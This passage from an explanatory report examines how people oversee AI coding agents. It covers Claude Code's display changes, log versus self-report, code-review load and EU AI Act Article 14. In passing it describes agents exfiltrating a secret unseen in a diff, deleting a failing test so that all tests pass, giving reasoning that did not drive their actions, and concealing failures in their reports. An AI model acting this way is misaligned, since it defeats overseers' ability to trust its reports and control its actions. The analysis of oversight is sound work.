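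The assumption of perfect performance also makes any exchange above the minimum a waste in the model, because nobody misreads a picture or overlooks an obstacle. In a real plant, an extra look might catch such an error. Operators should therefore stay some distance above the minimum, but the simulation does not indicate how far.

The debris in the case study also never moves, so the rover's information goes out of date only because the rover drives on. Seeing farther therefore always extends how long a plan stays valid. If an aftershock moved the rubble, a 20-metre plan could become wrong as suddenly as a shorter one, and an operator who was not due to check it for another minute would find out late. Where the surroundings change quickly, the permitted age of a plan should depend on how fast they change as well as on how far the rover can see.

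The case study has one operator and one rover, and the researchers leave larger teams to later work. They have not tested whether designers make better decisions with the method than without it, or whether real operators experience the demands it identifies. For now, designers can use the method to find questions for an experiment, such as which division of work to try first.

IJtsma and Hargis propose displays that show how current a piece of information is or how much longer a plan will last, a suggestion that could be tested fairly easily. The convoy experiment suggests that the time remaining is more useful. An operator who reads that a fog report is one hour old still has to guess whether its age matters, and a rover operator who reads "path planned 20 seconds ago" could have the same problem. "Path good for another 15 seconds" takes up no more space and shows when to act, provided that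 the software can estimate the time correctly.

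## Coding agents that fold away their steps

A coding agent uses a large language model to write and change software on a user's instructions. One request can take hundreds of steps, so designers have to leave most of the detail off the screen. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, protested when it began to show the number of files it had read instead of their names. The shorter display reduced clutter in long runs, but some users had relied on the names to catch mistakes within seconds.

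### From a request to a result

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why a shop's website charges some customers twice. The language model can't open files itself, so it generates a request to search the project for the word "payment", and ordinary software runs the search and returns the result as text. The model then requests the files that look relevant, edits one of them, runs the project's automated tests, reads the error messages and edits again. This loop continues until the model generates a final message to the developer.

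An agent can also start other agents and give them part of the work. Since June 2026, Claude Code's sub-agents have been able to start their own sub-agents, with a limit of five levels when they run in the background (Anthropic, 2026). The display then has to condense the steps of several agents working at once.

An early mistake affects everything that follows. If the shop has separate code for payments from customers and payments to suppliers, and the agent opens the supplier files, it may spend twenty minutes making careful changes in the wrong place.

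### A count in place of file names

Earlier versions of Claude Code listed each file they read, with the number of lines. Tessl, a company that sells tools for coding agents, reproduced an example from a critic's blog post in which the list named package.json, tsconfig.json and README.md. A later version replaced the list with a single line giving the number of files, and users had to press a key to see the details.

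The critic, who writes as Yoshi, traced the change to version 2.1.20, released on 27 January 2026. In its release notes for that version, Anthropic mentioned only that the "collapsed read/search groups" now used the present tense during a step and the past tense afterwards, not that the file names had gone. On 11 February the blog post reached Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where the thread *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down* received 574 points within a day. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, confirmed that the condensed view was now the default and explained why.

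He wrote that when the product first appeared, the model could work for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026 it often ran for minutes, hours or days, and users complained that the output overwhelmed them. Anthropic's staff had tried the condensed view for over a month. He reported that most users preferred it, but admitted that it had "missed the mark" for some.

The most specific complaint came from a chief technology officer working in a large shared codebase, where files containing "payment" or "onboarding" could belong to unrelated parts of the business. This user wanted to see which files the agent chose in the first three seconds, and would then move on to another task. Another user had often interrupted the agent after seeing the file names and given it more context, which saved thousands of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Several people asked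 what they could do with the knowledge that the agent had read four files. From the count, users can tell that the agent is active, but they can hardly tell whether it is looking in the right place.

Anthropic changed "verbose mode", which had previously displayed much more, so that users who wanted the file names could see them there. Many users remembered the old behaviour and rejected the suggestion to use it, and Cherny later agreed that the team should probably have renamed the setting. Version 2.1.45, released on 17 February, displayed the current file or search pattern under the summary line while the agent was working on it, which restored the early cue for anyone watching at that moment. The names still disappeared once the step ended, according to *Show File in Collapsed Read*, which describes a patch that restores them.

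Cherny expected to hide more as models improved, though he thought they were not yet good enough. Seeing which files an agent opens may still be useful with better models, as a rough calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose one run in 50 starts in the wrong place and wastes 20 minutes. A five-second look at the file names then saves an average of 24 seconds per run. If better models start in the wrong place in only one run in 500, but each run takes three hours, the same look still saves about 22 seconds. This assumes that the developer recognises every false start and would otherwise wait for the result, since someone who does other work in the meantime loses less time.

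Neither side published measurements of how the change affected people's work. Staff preferences are weak evidence, since experiments with transparent displays have found that operators can dislike information that helps them. The users who complained were also self-selected and may have been unusually attentive.

### What each view lets a user notice, predict and stop

A file list is one of several ways to follow an agent. Each is useful at a different point in the run:

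| View | What a user can notice | What a user can predict | What a user can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live activity list | A search in the wrong place, within seconds | Roughly what the agent will do next | The run, before it wastes much work |
| Expandable log | Any recorded step, for a user who opens the log and knows what to look for | Little, because it covers past steps | Usually only later steps |
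| Stated plan | A misunderstood request | The intended course, if the agent keeps to it | The whole approach, before the first edit |
| Code comparison | Every changed line | How the software will behave, for a skilled reader | The change, before it joins the shared code |
| Approval request | One proposed action | The agent's next step | That step, before it takes effect |

A diff, which shows the old and new versions of the code side by side, is the most complete account of what the agent changed, but it can omit other things the agent did. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that running commands or reading secrets may never appear in a code change. For example, an agent could copy the shop's payment password to an outside server while fixing the double charge, and the diff could show nothing wrong.

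Approval requests can cover that gap if people read them, but according to the same paper, people often pay them little attention. In March 2026 Anthropic let Claude Code run more harmless commands without asking, such as those that list running programs. Claude Code's auto mode replaces the requests with background safety checks. With fewer requests, users can pay more attention to each one, but they also lose the pauses in which they would have learned what the agent was about to do.

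Some questions are worth interrupting the user for. One Hacker News user watched the agent search an entire directory tree for a fact it had lost when the software condensed a long session. The user could have supplied the fact immediately and wished the agent had asked. Like the software pilot in the drone crew, the agent did not tell its teammate what the teammate needed to know.

A plan gives a developer the earliest chance to correct an agent, but it can go out of date. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that an agent's path emerges as it works, with each result redirecting it. A developer who agreed with the agent at the start can therefore still lose effective oversight later. The argument is theoretical, but it gives a good reason to show the plan next to the actions. A developer could then see that the agent had moved from "fix the double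 charge" to rewriting the login page. Model updates make this more important because they can make an agent less predictable, and the same request may lead to a different course next month.

### The record and the agent's own account

The software that carries out an agent's requests can record each one with its time and result. A recorded request to open invoices.py is strong evidence that the agent opened the file. The model generates the explanation of these requests, so a statement such as "I checked the invoices" is evidence only that the model generated it.

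*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and other research in which agents' reports concealed failures. A user in the Hacker News thread described a milder mismatch. In its displayed reasoning, the model often listed things it needed to look up, but then did not look them up. The displayed reasoning was still useful to this user, who could tell from the mismatch when to step in.

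A record can be accurate and still leave out important details. An entry showing that all the tests passed is accurate even if the agent deleted the failing test a minute earlier, and the record doesn't include the reason for the deletion. "Read 4 files" is also accurate, but it doesn't identify the files. Users need enough detail to check the agent's account against its actions, and the display should clearly distinguish that account from the record of actions.

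Claude Code now shows less of the model's reasoning by default. In a later post, Cherny wrote that most people did not look at the reasoning, that hiding it did not affect how the model reasoned, and that skipping the summaries reduced delays. Anthropic's documentation lists a setting that restores the summaries. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

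### How developers supervise agents

Researchers have begun to study what developers do with these views. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combined 13 field observations with a survey of 99 developers with at least three years of professional experience. The developers planned the work, actively supervised the agents and gave them only a few tasks at a time. They did not always read the code, and they kept agents away from complex tasks and core business logic. The study describes the tools of 2025, so developers may now delegate more.

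Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight. Developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it run and reviewed the result. They also took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the developers interviewed also treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, but they fail when the tests miss the relevant case or the agent departs from its plan.

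Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, so the interviews show what some developers do, but not how common those practices are. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found a similar emphasis on planning. Developers put most of their supervision into the plan so they would have less to do later, and some had several agents criticise it. They also kept the plan in view during the work. One developer thought agents were good at carrying out instructions but "pretty bad at preserving product direction over time".

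This way of working resembles the previews in the DARPA competition, where operators inspected a movement before the robot made it. It suits agents that work faster than anyone can follow. It also relies heavily on the final review, because that is where a developer who has stopped watching will find out if the agent departed from the plan.

### When code arrives faster than people can review it

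Developers normally submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can examine before it is merged into the shared code. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how agents affect this step in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They used records of 196,212 pull requests to follow 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, with the help of AI tools.

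The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
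| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The totals suggest that reviewers ran out of capacity more than diligence, although the percentages alone make them look careless. If the earlier percentages apply to the early-2025 level, people commented on 39 of every 100 pull requests at that time and did not review 11. For every 100 pull requests then, there were later 310, of which people commented on about 65 and did not review about 99. Reviewers therefore commented on more changes than before, while the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. He and colleagues also found that the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment.

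The company found no obvious fall in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop, but note that these measures do not capture undiscovered defects, service failures or code that will be hard to maintain. Their figures on review also come from a single company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI tools and did not limit spending on them.

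Code review also teaches the reviewer how a colleague's change affects the software, much as the shuttle controllers learned from conversations meant for someone else. An AI reviewer may find the same bug, but no colleague learns how the code works from its review. The study did not measure this loss, which would show only when somebody had to repair code that no person had read.

Studies of other projects seem to show the opposite. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, and that those from four of the five agents received more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code, and another study in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review. These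 findings can all be true if people skip some changes and spend longer on the rest. Comment counts also need careful interpretation, since bots wrote about half of all comments at the company that He and colleagues studied.

One response is to reserve human review for the most important changes. In July 2026, the programmer Simon Willison reported that the Claude Code team still reviewed critical changes by hand but relied increasingly on automated review for the "outer layers" of the product. This approach depends on classifying changes correctly, because a small display change can turn out to be critical for users.

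### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argued that the problem goes beyond a shortage of time. They claimed that "oversight degrades the overseer" because the more people rely on agents, the less they practise the judgement they need to supervise them. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued similarly that operators in automated industries who rarely control a process by hand lose the skill to do so, and then have to take over in the most difficult situations.

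The paper combines two effects that need different evidence. The first is a lapse of attention, where a capable developer approves the fortieth request of the day without reading it. The interviews about shortcuts and the reports of "approval fatigue" support this well. The evidence for the second effect, a lasting loss of skill, is more indirect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on automation in other fields, developers' own reports, and early brain-activity measurements from people who wrote essays with a language model. None of these shows that experienced developers get worse at finding bugs after a year of supervising agents.

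A direct test would give two groups of developers the same code with planted errors at the start and again a year later. During that year, one group would mainly supervise agents and the other would regularly write code without them. If the first group found fewer errors at the end, even when rested and warned to look carefully, fatigue could not explain the difference.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections:

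- People may adapt, as they did to search engines. The authors reply that a search engine returns documents for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as they happen. This shows that the new task is harder, but not that people cannot learn it. The developers who moved their effort into planning had already begun to adapt.
- Better displays may solve the problem. The authors partly agree, but point out that tired people do not read explanations, however good they are. Employers would also have to provide breaks, rotate staff and stop rewarding sheer output.
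- Better-trained models may make oversight unnecessary. The authors reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that companies often train models on people's approval. If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour plans that are easy to skim. The authors present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not observed it.

Several of the paper's remedies are worth trying even if the loss of skill proves small. Developers could write down their own solution before seeing the agent's, do some work without AI, and review related changes together once they are finished. Employers could plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. The paper acknowledges that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge individual staff.

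### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. In joint activity terms, the article covers observability and directability, but unlike the cockpit rule, it does not separately require predictable behaviour.

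Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks barely cover whether an overseer can realistically do all this at each decision. A provider could supply a complete log and a stop button, and the overseer might still not have time to read the log before it was too late to press the button.

The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its purpose. One group is AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The other is listed uses that can seriously affect people, including many in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. The EU has postponed the duties for both groups. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and set the new dates at 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

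Article 14 does not apply to an ordinary coding agent merely because it is an agent. A company that built an agent to rank job applicants would have to meet its requirements, since hiring is a listed use. If a developer used Claude Code to help write that ranking system, the article would apply to the finished system and not to Claude Code. Article 14 therefore doesn't oblige Anthropic to show developers the names of the files its agent reads.
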